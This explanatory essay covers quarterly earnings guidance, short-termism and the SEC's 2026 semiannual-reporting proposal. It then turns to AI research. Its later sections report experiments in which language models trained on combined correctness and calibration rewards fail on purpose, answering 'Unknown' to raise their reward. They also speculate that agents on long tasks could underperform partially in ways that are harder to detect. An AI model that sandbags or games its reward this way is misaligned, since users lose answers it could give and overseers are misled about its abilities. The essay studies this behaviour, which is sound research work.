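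One of their checks gives the critics some support. It compared companies that gave guidance after a loss of coverage only with companies that hadn't yet done so. In that comparison, *ordinary* guidance was associated with more real earnings management, by 0.12 to 0.14 percent of assets, which is unlikely to be due to chance. At the example company, that would be about $2.6 million a quarter. So forecasts that managers publish for reasons other than lost coverage, perhaps including to set a target they can beat, may be associated with slightly worse behaviour.

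The measure behind all these estimates is at least as rough as abnormal accruals. In the sample, it averaged 8.3 percent of assets in a single quarter, or $166 million at the example company, far more than managers could plausibly have moved.

### How regular guiders do in later years

Quinto (2020), in *Are Critics Right About Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*, found that American companies that had given guidance for at least 12 quarters in a row did better than companies that had given none for at least 12. The study used 63,331 company quarters from 2003 to 2015. If guidance led managers to sacrifice long-term performance, the companies that gave it every quarter should eventually have done worse.

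Quinto made the two groups comparable by giving some companies more weight than others. Suppose 60 percent of the guiders are large but only 30 percent of the non-guiders are. Counting each large non-guider as two companies and each small one as slightly more than half a company makes large companies 60 percent of both groups. The study did this for many characteristics at once, including profitability and the number of analysts.

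Regular guiders seemed more concerned with the short term than non-guiders. They were more likely to just meet analysts' final forecast rather than just miss it, and their annual reports used more short-term words relative to long-term ones. But over the next three and five years, they had higher share returns, return on assets and operating cash flow. They also spent more on research than Quinto's model predicted and were less likely to underinvest in it. Spending on buildings, equipment and acquisitions did not clearly differ between the two groups.

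This contradicts Cheng and colleagues on both research spending and later performance. The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Cheng and colleagues studied the three years after the October 2000 rule against private guidance. García Osma and colleagues point out that many companies began publishing forecasts because of that rule and soon stopped, and that these companies differed from other forecasting companies in ways connected with short-termism. Quinto's requirement of 12 quarters in a row would exclude many of them.

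That requirement could also make guidance look better than it is. A company whose business deteriorates may stop forecasting, so companies that keep forecasting for three years are likely to be the steadier ones. Weighting, like matching, can't correct for what researchers don't measure, so Quinto warns that the results don't show what guidance would do for companies that choose not to give it. The results do make it hard to argue that companies that guide regularly are, on average, seriously harming their long-term prospects. The study also cites earlier work that found no rise in investment after companies stopped guiding.

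### What research cuts cost shareholders and the economy

The largest estimate of the economic cost comes from a study of analysts' forecasts, not companies' own. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compared American companies whose yearly profit just met the forecast analysts had made at the start of the year with companies that just missed theirs. The data covered about 1,500 mostly large companies between 1990 and 2018.

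At companies that just met the forecast, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less than at companies that just missed. Selling and administrative spending, which includes advertising, grew 3.5 percentage points less. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ between the two groups. Accounting rules may explain the contrast. Cancelling research adds its full cost to this year's profit, but cancelling a new building adds very little, because companies spread the cost of a building over many years.

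The cuts seem to have been real rather than relabelled expenses. Over the next four years, the number of new patents grew about 23 percentage points less at the companies that had just met their forecasts. Their managers were paid 3.6 percent more than managers at companies that just missed, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, compared with an average departure rate of 12.3 percent.

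Terry says these comparisons aren't causal. Suppose two similar companies are each on track to earn $0.99 a share when analysts expect $1.00. One cuts research and reports $1.00, while the other doesn't and reports $0.99. The company that met the forecast will show lower research spending, but meeting the forecast didn't cause the cut. The sudden change at the target is a sign that some companies cut research to reach it, but it doesn't measure how much research the pressure to meet forecasts prevents overall.

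Terry built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to the data. In the model, managers enjoy running large research programmes, so they would spend more on them than is good for shareholders. Boards respond by penalising managers who miss analysts' forecasts. The penalties restrain the overspending and raise the value of the average company by about 1 percent.

The rest of the economy loses, because other companies and consumers share in the benefits of research. Terry estimates that without the pressure, the American economy would grow about 0.05 percentage points faster each year, which would make it about 1 percent larger after 20 years. The total loss to people's welfare is equivalent to losing about 1 percent of what they consume.

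If Terry is right, critics of short-term targets are correct that the targets do harm, but the harm falls on everyone except shareholders, who gain. Fuller and Jensen had worried that companies were destroying their own value. Terry's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that managers would otherwise spend too much on research. If they would otherwise spend the right amount, the pressure to meet targets would make them spend too little, and shareholders would lose, as they do in Stein's model.

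It is also unclear how much of the cost belongs to guidance, since analysts would still set targets if companies published none.

### When a research cut may be good news

Cutting research to reach a target may sometimes give investors accurate information. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) considers a company whose share price has fallen for reasons unrelated to its business. Its managers know the fall is temporary, but investors can't tell and have little reason to believe the managers' reassurances about future growth.

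Suppose two companies, each with 100 million shares, have suffered the same fall in share price. One is sound and heading for earnings of $0.96 a share, while the other has lasting problems and is heading for $0.80. Ignoring tax, the sound company can report $1.00 by cutting $4 million from research, but the weak one would have to cut $20 million, including some of its best projects. If the weak company's managers would lose more from those cuts than they would gain from a higher share price, only the sound company will report $1.00, and investors can use reported earnings to tell the two apart.

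Investors in this model respond to the higher earnings but don't see the research cuts. The signal is still costly because the company gives up worthwhile research. A very strong company doesn't need to send it, because its earnings are convincing without any cuts.

Aghamolla and colleagues tested the idea using a scandal that began in September 2003, when American regulators investigated several mutual fund companies for illegal trading. Customers withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies unconnected to the scandal. The researchers measured how much of each company these funds owned. Companies where the funds' ownership was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation) were 16.4 percentage points more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts while cutting research. That increase is larger than the average likelihood, which was 11.2 percent.

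Among the companies more exposed to the scandal, those that reached the forecast this way had better share returns when they announced their results. Their returns over the next three years were also better than those of a matched group of companies whose problems were more likely to be permanent. These later returns are weaker evidence for the signal, because a share price that falls due to forced selling may recover whatever the company does about research.

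Investors don't always welcome such behaviour. Tong and Zhang found that they penalise companies for cutting research to meet a target, and Shore found that they regarded the accruals companies used to follow analysts' forecasts as costly to the company. Tong and Zhang's finding can hold alongside that of Aghamolla and colleagues, who saw a favourable reaction only where the scandal had probably pushed the share price down temporarily.

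Other studies also disagree about how companies perform afterwards. In their review of earlier work, García Osma and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Katherine Gunny, which found that companies that changed their operations to raise earnings went on to get better results. They also cite a 2009 study by Bhojraj and colleagues, which found that companies that beat their targets by holding down spending went on to do worse than companies that missed with sounder earnings.

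Aghamolla and colleagues' argument applies only when managers have no cheaper way to convince investors, such as publishing a forecast that investors trust because the company's earlier forecasts were accurate.

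## Does the behaviour stop when companies stop forecasting?

If publishing a forecast leads managers to bend results toward it, they should bend them less once they stop publishing. Stopping therefore looks like a good test of whether forecasting causes the bending. Researchers can compare each company with itself a year or two earlier, so lasting differences between companies, such as a careful finance chief or a steady business, don't distort the comparison.

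But companies choose when to stop, and they often stop after poor results, as did two of the companies Graham and colleagues interviewed. Poor results affect research spending and accounts whether or not a company gives guidance. Suppose a company that normally spends $80 million a year on research cuts this to $70 million in a bad year. It then stops giving guidance, business recovers, and research spending returns to $80 million. Spending has risen by $10 million since guidance ended, but the recovery would have raised it anyway.

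A before-and-after comparison can also understate the benefit of ending guidance. If business keeps getting worse, the company might cut research from $70 million to $65 million without guidance, but to $60 million under the pressure of a forecast. The comparison would show a $5 million fall, even though ending guidance preserved $5 million of research spending.

Researchers can solve only part of this problem by comparing companies that stopped forecasting with companies that had equally poor results but continued. Managers who expect more bad news have a stronger reason to stop than managers who expect a recovery, and researchers can't see what either group expects.

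### The companies that stopped

In December 2002 Coca-Cola announced that it would no longer forecast its quarterly or annual earnings. Its chief executive, Douglas Daft, argued that the company should not run its business on short-term expectations. In the same year, Fuller and Jensen urged chief executives to give up guidance. McDonald's and AT&T also announced that they would stop forecasting. Some newly listed companies, including Google, never started. Call and colleagues report that the finance chief of one, the clothing maker Hanesbrands, didn't want to worry each quarter about being "a penny long or a penny short".

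In surveys by NIRI, the investor relations association, the share of companies giving quarterly guidance fell from 75 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2007. Counts of large companies show a gentler decline. Babcock and Williamson cite research in which the share approached 50 percent in 2004, and their own figures for the S&P 500 fall from 36.0 percent in 2010 to 27.8 percent in 2016. The 2010 figure is higher than NIRI's for 2007, but guidance probably didn't revive in between. The two sources cover different companies, and Babcock and Williamson counted only those with a consistent guidance policy.

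The practice has since continued at a lower level. By early October 2026, 116 companies in the S&P 500, about 23 percent of the index, had given guidance for the third quarter.

Many companies that don't forecast quarterly earnings still forecast annual earnings. In 2016, 31.4 percent of the S&P 500 companies that Babcock and Williamson counted gave annual guidance, and 40.8 percent gave no earnings guidance. A company that drops its quarterly forecast may still have a published annual forecast to meet.

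### What changed afterwards

Houston, Lev and Tucker (2010), in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, compared companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance with companies that continued. They found no appreciable rise in long-term investment among those that stopped, although critics of guidance had expected one. Poor performance was a major reason for stopping, so weak business could have hidden some benefit. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that quarterly forecasts were preventing a large amount of worthwhile spending.

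The accounts don't seem to improve either. Call and colleagues found that average abnormal accruals rose at companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance, although poor business could explain the rise too.

In *Is Silence Golden?* (2011), Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal studied companies that stopped forecasting, some with an announcement and some quietly. They too found that these companies had performed worse beforehand than those that kept forecasting. Share prices fell on average when a company announced that it was stopping. Investors may have disliked losing the forecasts or guessed that managers had bad news coming.

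The second explanation fits better with Babcock and Williamson's finding that guidance policy had no effect on the valuation of S&P 500 companies between 2010 and 2016. If investors paid extra for guidance itself, companies that gave it should have been worth more. However, Babcock and Williamson's organization campaigns against quarterly guidance. Companies also chose their own policies, so those that gave guidance may have differed from the others in ways that affected their valuations.

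Both studies of companies that stopped also found that outsiders became less well informed, as analysts' forecasts grew less accurate and further apart. By contrast, Hu, Hwang and Jiang (2012) found an improvement in *information asymmetry*, the gap between what better-informed and less-informed investors know. After companies stopped quarterly guidance, this gap shrank more at those that had guided in at least three quarters of the previous year than at those that had guided less often.

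These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that with guidance, professional investors typically misjudge a company's earnings by two cents a share and ordinary investors by five. Without it, the professionals are wrong by six cents and the others by seven. Both groups' estimates are worse, but the gap between them has narrowed from three cents to one. This could happen if professionals had been better at interpreting the company's forecasts. As Call and colleagues describe it, the result also comes from comparing companies that had given guidance regularly with companies that had given it occasionally. Both kinds had stopped, so the result can't show whether either would have done better by continuing.

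Some evidence suggests that stopping changes who owns the shares. Babcock and Williamson cite a 2016 working paper by Kim, Su and Zhu, who compared companies that ended quarterly guidance with companies that didn't. The companies that ended it gained a larger proportion of long-term institutional investors, and their share prices came to depend more on long-term earnings and less on analysts' short-term forecasts. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice less of their future earnings to raise current ones when they care less about today's share price, so patient shareholders could reduce the pressure to do this over several years. Companies may also stop because they already expect such shareholders to support them.

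### The proposal to report twice a year

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), proposed in May, would let companies report their actual results twice a year. It would neither ban nor require forecasts, and it makes no general change to the rules on guidance, so a company could report twice a year and still forecast every quarter.

Companies now file three quarterly reports and an annual report each year. The proposal would let them replace the three quarterly reports with a single half-year report. They would choose each year by ticking a box on the annual report, and they couldn't switch partway through the year. The half-year report would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly one. Nearly 6,000 companies would have the option. The United States last had half-yearly reporting between 1955 and 1970, when the required reports contained much less information.

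The SEC estimates that a company would save $198,000 a year in direct costs. At the example company, with 100 million shares, that is a fifth of a cent per share. Supporters also expect managers to spend less time on paperwork and more on strategy, and hope that lower costs will lead more companies to go public. In a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq stock exchange, half the companies said their employees spent at least 300 hours a quarter on the requirements.

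Some supporters argue that fewer reports would make managers less short-sighted. The SEC's review of the research calls the evidence on business decisions mixed:

| Change studied | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| American companies moving from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, 1950–1970 | A large decline in investment |
| European companies required to move from half-yearly to quarterly reports | More overproduction and spending cuts of the kind used to raise earnings |
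| British companies required to report quarterly from 2007 | No significant change in investment |
| Companies near the size at which Singapore required quarterly reports | No sign of short-sighted investment, but lower value at smaller companies |

A 2017 study by Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues suggests that European managers changed how they ran the business when they had to report more often. Their own quarterly earnings forecasts probably weren't the cause, because such forecasts are very rare among large European companies. Babcock and Williamson found them at only 0.7 percent of the Euro Stoxx 300 in 2016. The two sets of companies and years don't match exactly, so this is suggestive, but it fits Stein's argument that managers inflate earnings because investors react to the results.

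Reporting every six months instead of every three would remove some of the deadlines that make such changes worthwhile. If a company's financial year ends in December, moving a sale from April to March raises first-quarter revenue but doesn't change half-year revenue, though moving one from July to June would still increase it.

The remaining gaps would be larger, though. Suppose results typically differ from expectations by four cents a share each quarter, and the surprises are independent from one quarter to the next. Over six months they partly cancel, leaving a typical gap of about 5.7 cents. If managers close three-quarters of every gap, they move earnings by a total of 12 cents a year with four reports and about 8.5 cents with two. This assumes that the company doesn't publish quarterly results voluntarily, which would keep the old deadlines in place.

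Many companies would probably keep publishing quarterly results even if they no longer had to. The SEC found that larger companies published a separate earnings announcement alongside about 92 percent of their quarterly reports, and smaller companies alongside about 56 percent. In Britain, fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped issuing quarterly updates by the end of 2015, a year after the requirement ended. But British updates had been short, and many contained no sales or earnings figures, so continuing them cost little.

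American investment professionals expect less from voluntary reporting. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that only 32 percent of 2,500 surveyed by the CFA Institute thought companies would keep filing quarterly, and 62 percent opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones.

Opponents mainly worry that investors would go longer without reliable information, and that this would hurt some more than others. A fund can buy satellite images of shops to estimate a retailer's sales between reports, but someone saving for retirement usually can't. The SEC cites research finding that access to such images widened the gap between investors. It also acknowledges that a company choosing its own reporting schedule might ignore the harm to everyone else, including investors who use its results to value its competitors.

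The *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, opposes the plan. It says that Britain and the European Union saw no improvement in valuations or in the market for new listings after they dropped mandatory quarterly reports, and that quarterly reports discipline managers. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, would rather simplify the disclosure rules than make reports less frequent. The Investment Adviser Association likewise suggested trimming the quarterly form.

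Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, counted more than 170,000 original public comment letters by 8 August, and 99.5 percent of them opposed the plan (MLex, *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*). Zach's *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (2026) described the opposition as the largest any federal rule proposal had ever drawn. People who write to a regulator aren't a representative sample, as the much narrower majority in the CFA Institute's survey suggests. Companies may be more favourable. In Nasdaq's 2019 survey, 75 percent of 183 listed companies thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reporting.

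The SEC's plan to allow semiannual reporting was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when a group of Wharton professors argued that the SEC had overstated the plan's benefits and understated its harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had promised to move quickly, but SEC rules typically take 18 months to two years to complete, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Unveils Proposal to Allow for Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

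### When the analysts' forecast remains

Analysts can still publish forecasts after a company stops giving guidance. Babcock and Williamson argue that a miss may then reflect badly on the analysts instead of the company. But Shore found that earnings followed the analysts' consensus forecast even when it moved for reasons unrelated to the company.

Ending guidance may also make it harder for companies to meet analysts' consensus forecast. The financial writer Vahan Janjigian warned in 2003 that the gap between analysts' forecasts and actual earnings would grow without guidance, and later studies found that analysts' forecasts were less accurate for companies that stopped giving it.

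The earlier calculation of how much of a gap an agent closes can include both targets. Suppose a company has forecast earnings of $1.00 a share, the consensus is also $1.00, and the company is heading for $0.96. Managers face a penalty of twice the square of the remaining gap, in cents, for missing their own forecast, and the square of that gap for missing the consensus. The penalty for moving the result is the square of the adjustment. The two targets have a combined weight of 3, against 1 for the adjustment, so the managers close three-quarters of the gap and report $0.99.

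If the company had never given guidance, its managers would consider only the analysts' consensus forecast. They would close half of any gap between earnings and the consensus, because the weight on the consensus equals the cost of adjusting earnings. How they adjusted earnings would then depend on where analysts had set their forecasts.

| Analysts' consensus without guidance | Gap to the consensus | Adjustment | Reported earnings |
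|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 4 cents | 2 cents | $0.98 |
| $1.02 | 6 cents | 3 cents | $0.99 |
| $1.04 | 8 cents | 4 cents | $1.00 |

With the consensus at $1.00, removing the company's forecast cuts the adjustment from three cents to two. At $1.02, removing it makes no difference, and at $1.04 the managers adjust more than they did with guidance, even though they care less about missing the consensus. In this example, ending guidance reduces the adjustment only if it widens the gap by less than half.

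The company also can no longer close the gap honestly by announcing in November that it expects $0.96. Without guidance, managers have to wait for analysts to find out, accept the miss or raise reported earnings. Managers who would have used guidance to set an easy target can't do that either, and some may turn to accruals or spending cuts instead.

Houston and colleagues may have found no rise in investment because companies that stopped forecasting removed only one source of pressure. Analysts still published a target, and they had less information with which to set it. Ending guidance is most likely to change behaviour at companies where managers care much more about their own forecast than about the consensus, and where analysts can predict earnings well without the company's help.

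## Do AI models trained on both rewards fail on purpose?

Researchers can't set how much a company's managers care about their own forecast, but they can train copies of the same AI model with different weights on forecast accuracy and count how many questions each copy gets right. If a heavy weight rewards failure, as the algebra predicts, copies trained with it should give up on questions they would probably get wrong.

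Tan and colleagues ran this test on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 4, three small open models with roughly two to four billion parameters each. The models reasoned about a question, answered it and then stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. During training they made eight attempts at each question.

The most informative dataset was a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of reading questions. In the original, each question comes with ten passages, and the model needs two of them to answer. Tan and colleagues removed two passages from every question. For about a third of the questions they removed only irrelevant passages, for another third one of the two the model needed, and for the rest both. In the last group, the model could answer only from what it already knew.

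### Which questions the models gave up on

When the reward depended only on forecast accuracy, all three models almost stopped giving right answers. This was expected, since the reward gave no credit for right answers.

Some of the rewards also gave 1 point for a right answer. With *k* = 2, a model can expect a higher reward from failing on purpose when its chance of being right is below 50 percent. With an equally weighted logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65 percent. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 was right after training under each reward.

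| Questions | Success only | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, both needed passages present | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, one missing | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, both missing | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Original HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepMath (difficult mathematics) | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
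| BigMath (mixed mathematics), easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |

On the modified reading questions, with *k* = 2, the model lost 16 percent of its right answers when both needed passages were present and 54 percent when both were missing. With the logarithmic score, it lost 68 and 90 percent. The model lost a larger share of its right answers on harder questions, as expected from the incentive.

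The differences between datasets fit the prediction less well. Both rewards did serious damage on the two datasets where ordinary training left the model right 42 percent of the time, but little on the two where it was right about two-thirds of the time. However, the incentive applies to each question separately, so the model should also have given up on the hard BigMath questions. Under *k* = 2 it kept answering them, earning an average of about −0.10 when failing them all would have earned roughly zero.

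On DeepMath the model made the opposite mistake. On the easiest group of questions, the copy trained with *k* = 1 would have averaged about 0.06 per question if scored with *k* = 2, so answering those questions would have scored higher than failing them. The copy trained with *k* = 2 still failed them. Once a model gives up on nearly every question, all eight of its attempts at a question get about the same score, and training has no successful attempts to make more likely. The model may then keep failing even where trying would score higher.

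On the modified reading questions, the model came closer to the best strategy, and giving up on some of the questions increased its reward. The copy trained with *k* = 2 averaged about 0.05 under its own reward. The *k* = 1 copy, which tried harder, would have averaged only 0.01 under that reward, and failing every question would have earned zero.

### Answers of "Unknown"

Tan and colleagues published some of the attempts that Qwen 2.5 made in the last step of its training with *k* = 2. They picked three questions to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it was. On the first question, all eight attempts named the same company, with a confidence of 60 or 70. On the third, all eight said "Unknown" or something similar, with a confidence of 0. On the second, six attempts did the same and two answered "Hog", with confidences of 60 and 70, so the model had a guess available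 but usually didn't offer it.

A model can learn to do this without planning to. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of being right and states 70 percent confidence. With *k* = 2, a right answer scores 0.82 and a wrong one −0.98, so its attempts average −0.62. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores about zero. Training then makes "Unknown" more likely because it scored better than the other attempts.

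The researchers had another language model judge whether each answer from Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 amounted to giving up. These are its counts for the questions where both needed passages were missing.

| Training | Qwen 3 gave up | Qwen 3 was right | Gemma 4 gave up | Gemma 4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 11% | 42% | 9% |
| Success only | 6% | 21% | 0.3% | 17% |
| *k* = 1 | 25% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
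| *k* = 2 | 53% | 14% | 67% | 7% |
| Logarithmic score | 66% | 11% | 9% | 18% |

A second judge counted more answers as giving up (84 percent for Gemma 4 with *k* = 2, for example), but it also found that *k* = 2 made both models give up far more often than training for success alone did.

These figures allow a rough check on whether the models gave up on the right questions. With *k* = 2, Qwen 3 gave up on the hardest questions 47 percentage points more often than when trained for success alone, and its accuracy on them was about 7.5 points lower. So it would have gotten about 16 percent of those extra questions right. For Gemma 4 the figure is 15 percent. On questions with one needed passage missing, it is 38 percent for Qwen 3 and 34 percent for Gemma 4. All four figures are below 50 percent, the range in which failing on purpose earns more reward on average than trying when *k* is 2.

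Most of the abandoned attempts would therefore have been wrong, and many users would rather read "Unknown" than a bad guess. "Unknown" is also often an honest answer to these reading questions, because the researchers had removed the passage that contained the fact. Users do lose the minority of guesses that would have been right. The collapse on DeepMath is harder to justify, since those questions included everything the model needed to solve them.

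### What else could explain it

Before this training, Qwen 3 already gave up on 27 percent of the hardest reading questions and Gemma 4 on 42 percent. Training for success alone nearly eliminated this behavior. Training with *k* = 1 left it almost unchanged in Qwen 3, even though failing never increases the reward at that setting.

The likely reason is that the models start out overconfident. Before training with these rewards, Qwen 2.5 stated an average confidence of 81 percent on the modified reading questions and got 28 percent right. If a model has a 20 percent chance of answering a question correctly and *k* = 1, an attempt at 70 percent confidence earns an average of −0.21, so "Unknown" at zero confidence scores better. Once the model has learned to state 20 percent, an attempt earns an average of 0.04, which is only slightly better than giving up. So even a safe reward can teach a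 model to give up early in training, and later gives it little incentive to start trying again.

This habit can't explain all of the effect of *k* = 2, because both models gave up far more often under that reward than they had before training. But the same reward can produce very different habits in different models, and small changes in a safe reward can also matter. Gemma 4 gave up on 3 percent of the hardest questions under *k* = 1 and on 39 percent under another safe reward, which penalized overconfidence a little less than underconfidence. The logarithmic score should have given Gemma 4 a stronger incentive to give up than *k* = 2 did, but the model gave up on only 9 percent of the hardest questions under that score and answered as well as it did after ordinary training.

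Training of this kind is also unstable. Qwen 3 answered 79 percent of the DeepMath questions correctly when trained with the logarithmic score, but only 45 percent when trained for success alone. The incentive should produce the opposite result, but it probably has little to do with the gap, because more than half of the second model's responses were badly formatted. In a few runs with Qwen 2.5, stated confidence stayed at about 10 for hundreds of steps while the answers kept improving, apparently because the model was using a 10-point scale instead of the 100-point one. Tan and colleagues repeated those runs and reported the new results.

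Instability probably doesn't explain the collapse of Qwen 2.5 on DeepMath. The researchers trained 11 copies on that dataset with rewards that included points for success. The two copies whose rewards favored failure fell to zero accuracy, while the other nine got between 26 and 43 percent right. If two of the 11 copies had collapsed at random, the chance of it being those two would have been 1 in 55.

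Rewards that favor failure also tend to punish confident mistakes harshly, and harsh penalties might by themselves lead a model to stop answering. One of the safe rewards helps separate the two explanations. It gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer at the highest possible confidence loses about 4.3 points, compared with 2 points under *k* = 2. If harshness were the cause, this reward should have done more damage than *k* = 2. It cut right answers on DeepMath from 42 to 26 percent, but *k* = 2 cut them to zero with a milder penalty.

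So the incentive to fail is probably the main cause of the largest falls, while old habits and unstable training affect how far each model goes. The paper reports only one trained model for each combination of model, dataset and reward, so a single unusual run could explain some of the results. A useful next experiment would be to tell a model trained with *k* = 2 that it must guess. If it then got as many questions right as a model trained for success alone, it would have been withholding answers it could give. If it got fewer right, training would have removed some of its ability or never built it.

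### Training with a safe weight

Giving forecast accuracy the same weight as success seems to reduce the share of correct answers very little. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 reading questions, some with needed passages removed. On HotpotQA, the model trained with *k* = 1 was right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.0 percent for a copy trained for success alone. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the copy. A separate seven-billion-parameter model, trained only to predict whether another model's answers were right, had a calibration error of 0.07, and using it meant running two models.

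The improvement partly carried over to six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Calibration error on these datasets rose from 0.40 before any training to 0.46 after ordinary training, but was 0.21 after training with *k* = 1. The model trained with *k* = 1 also got slightly more answers right than the one given ordinary training (56.2 percent against 53.9).

Tan and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues also trained models with *k* = 1. Leaving out one run that formatting errors spoiled, they made eight comparisons with ordinary training on the kind of questions the model had practised. The model trained with *k* = 1 got fewer right in seven of them, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. This small but fairly consistent drop could come from models still giving up on some questions, or from slower learning. Tan and colleagues found that models were generally slower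 to learn to answer when the reward punished overconfidence more.

Accuracy fell much further in one case, when Finlay and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model was right 54.0 percent of the time before either kind of training, 59.9 percent after training for success alone, and 42.8 percent after training with *k* = 1. Both kinds of training used only mathematics. The theorem establishes which behaviour earns the most reward, but it can't guarantee how a model will behave on questions unlike those it trained on. One of Damani and colleagues' models also did much worse on other subjects after learning from worked examples and then training with *k* = 1 on mathematics. They suspected the examples had made it forget other things. Neither fall is good evidence of deliberate failure, because neither reward favoured failing.

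### Forecasting before and after the work

Finlay and colleagues' CALIBER method scored the forecast the model gave before reasoning against its success rate over 32 attempts at the question. It scored the later forecast against whether the single answer was right. It then added both scores to the rewards for a right answer and correct formatting, giving all four equal weight.

Adding the early forecast hardly changes the accuracy weight, because that forecast is scored against the model's success rate over 32 attempts. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of solving the problem and learns nothing more about its chances while reasoning. An honest later forecast lowers its reward by *p*(1 − *p*) on average, as before. An honest early forecast lowers it by only *p*(1 − *p*)/32, because a success rate over 32 attempts varies much less than a single result. Together they act like an accuracy weight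 of about 1.03, so failing on purpose raises the reward only on problems the model has less than a 3 percent chance of solving, and even there by almost nothing. Scoring both forecasts against the single answer would have made the weight 2, which is high enough to reward deliberate failure.

The results on mathematics show no sign that the models were failing on purpose.

| Model | Training | Right answers | Calibration error |
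|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Success only | 78.9% | 0.21 |
| 7 billion parameters | *k* = 1, one forecast after answering | 78.6% | 0.09 |
| 7 billion parameters | CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.03 |
| 30 billion parameters | Success only | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| 30 billion parameters | *k* = 1, one forecast after answering | 82.6% | 0.03 |
| 30 billion parameters | CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.02 |

CALIBER's calibration errors are for the later forecast. To test whether each forecast needed its own target, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. The smaller model did about as well on mathematics after the swap, but both models became less well calibrated on trivia and science.

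The early forecasts were much less useful, especially from the larger model. On mathematics, its average early forecast was 94 percent for problems it went on to solve and 91 percent for problems it got wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it forecast an 88 percent chance of success and was right about 5 percent of the time. After answering, its average confidence fell to 53 percent for right answers and 44 percent for wrong ones, which was still far too high but closer to its actual accuracy.

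Besides discouraging deliberate failure, the reward for right answers was meant to keep the model competitive with one trained only for success. Finlay and colleagues left it out at first, because when they trained everything at once, the early forecasts settled on a handful of values and never recovered. They rewarded only the early forecast and correct formatting for the first 400 of 500 steps with the smaller model and the first 100 with the larger one. During that time, a model could have earned the full reward by forecasting zero and failing every problem.

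The smaller model still got 78.0 percent of problems right after this training, slightly more than the 76.1 percent it got before. The way training gives credit probably explains why its accuracy didn't collapse. This stage scored all 32 early forecasts for a problem against the same success rate. A failed attempt therefore scored no better than a successful one with the same forecast, so there was little incentive to fail. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, each attempt's score depended on its own result, so an attempt that gave up got the full benefit of being predictable. The smaller model's result is weaker evidence than it could be, because the last 100 steps did reward success and may have restored some lost ability.

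### Long tasks and partial credit

All three papers tested models on questions with a single answer that a grader marks right or wrong. None tested them on long tasks, such as writing a large program, where a model takes many steps and can finish part of the work.

Partial credit could weaken the incentive to fail. Suppose a program scores 0.1 for each of ten tests it passes. A model is certain to pass seven and has an even chance of passing the other three, which succeed or fail together. If it tries all ten and forecasts its expected score of 0.85, it will score either 1.0 or 0.7, so the squared error will be 0.0225 either way. Stopping after seven tests would guarantee 0.7, which is better only if *k* is above about 6.7. With a single right-or-wrong answer and even odds, failing on purpose is better whenever *k* is above 2.

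But a model that stopped after passing seven tests would be harder to catch. Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 mostly failed by openly giving up, which a developer can find by searching for answers like "Unknown". A program that passes seven tests looks like an honest effort that fell short. A long task also gives a model many chances to skip a risky step, and each skipped step may lower the final score only slightly.

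Another gap is that none of the three papers combined a weight above 1 with a forecast made before the work and scored against the model's own result. In the experiments where failing could raise the reward, the models stated their confidence after answering. They gave up first and then correctly predicted that they had failed. Finlay and colleagues asked for a forecast beforehand, but used a reward that almost never favors failure. With a weight of 2, as in the earlier example, a model that has honestly forecast a 20 percent chance of success gets a higher reward by making sure it fails.

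## How far the comparison between companies and AI agents holds

To move a result toward a forecast, a manager needs to know roughly what the result would otherwise be. At the example company, the finance staff had to project $0.96 before anyone could look for the missing four cents. An AI *agent*, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor, would similarly need to know roughly how its own work was going to turn out.

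### How well agents forecast their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software problems of a kind that typically requires changing about four files. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
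|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when asked to find bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |

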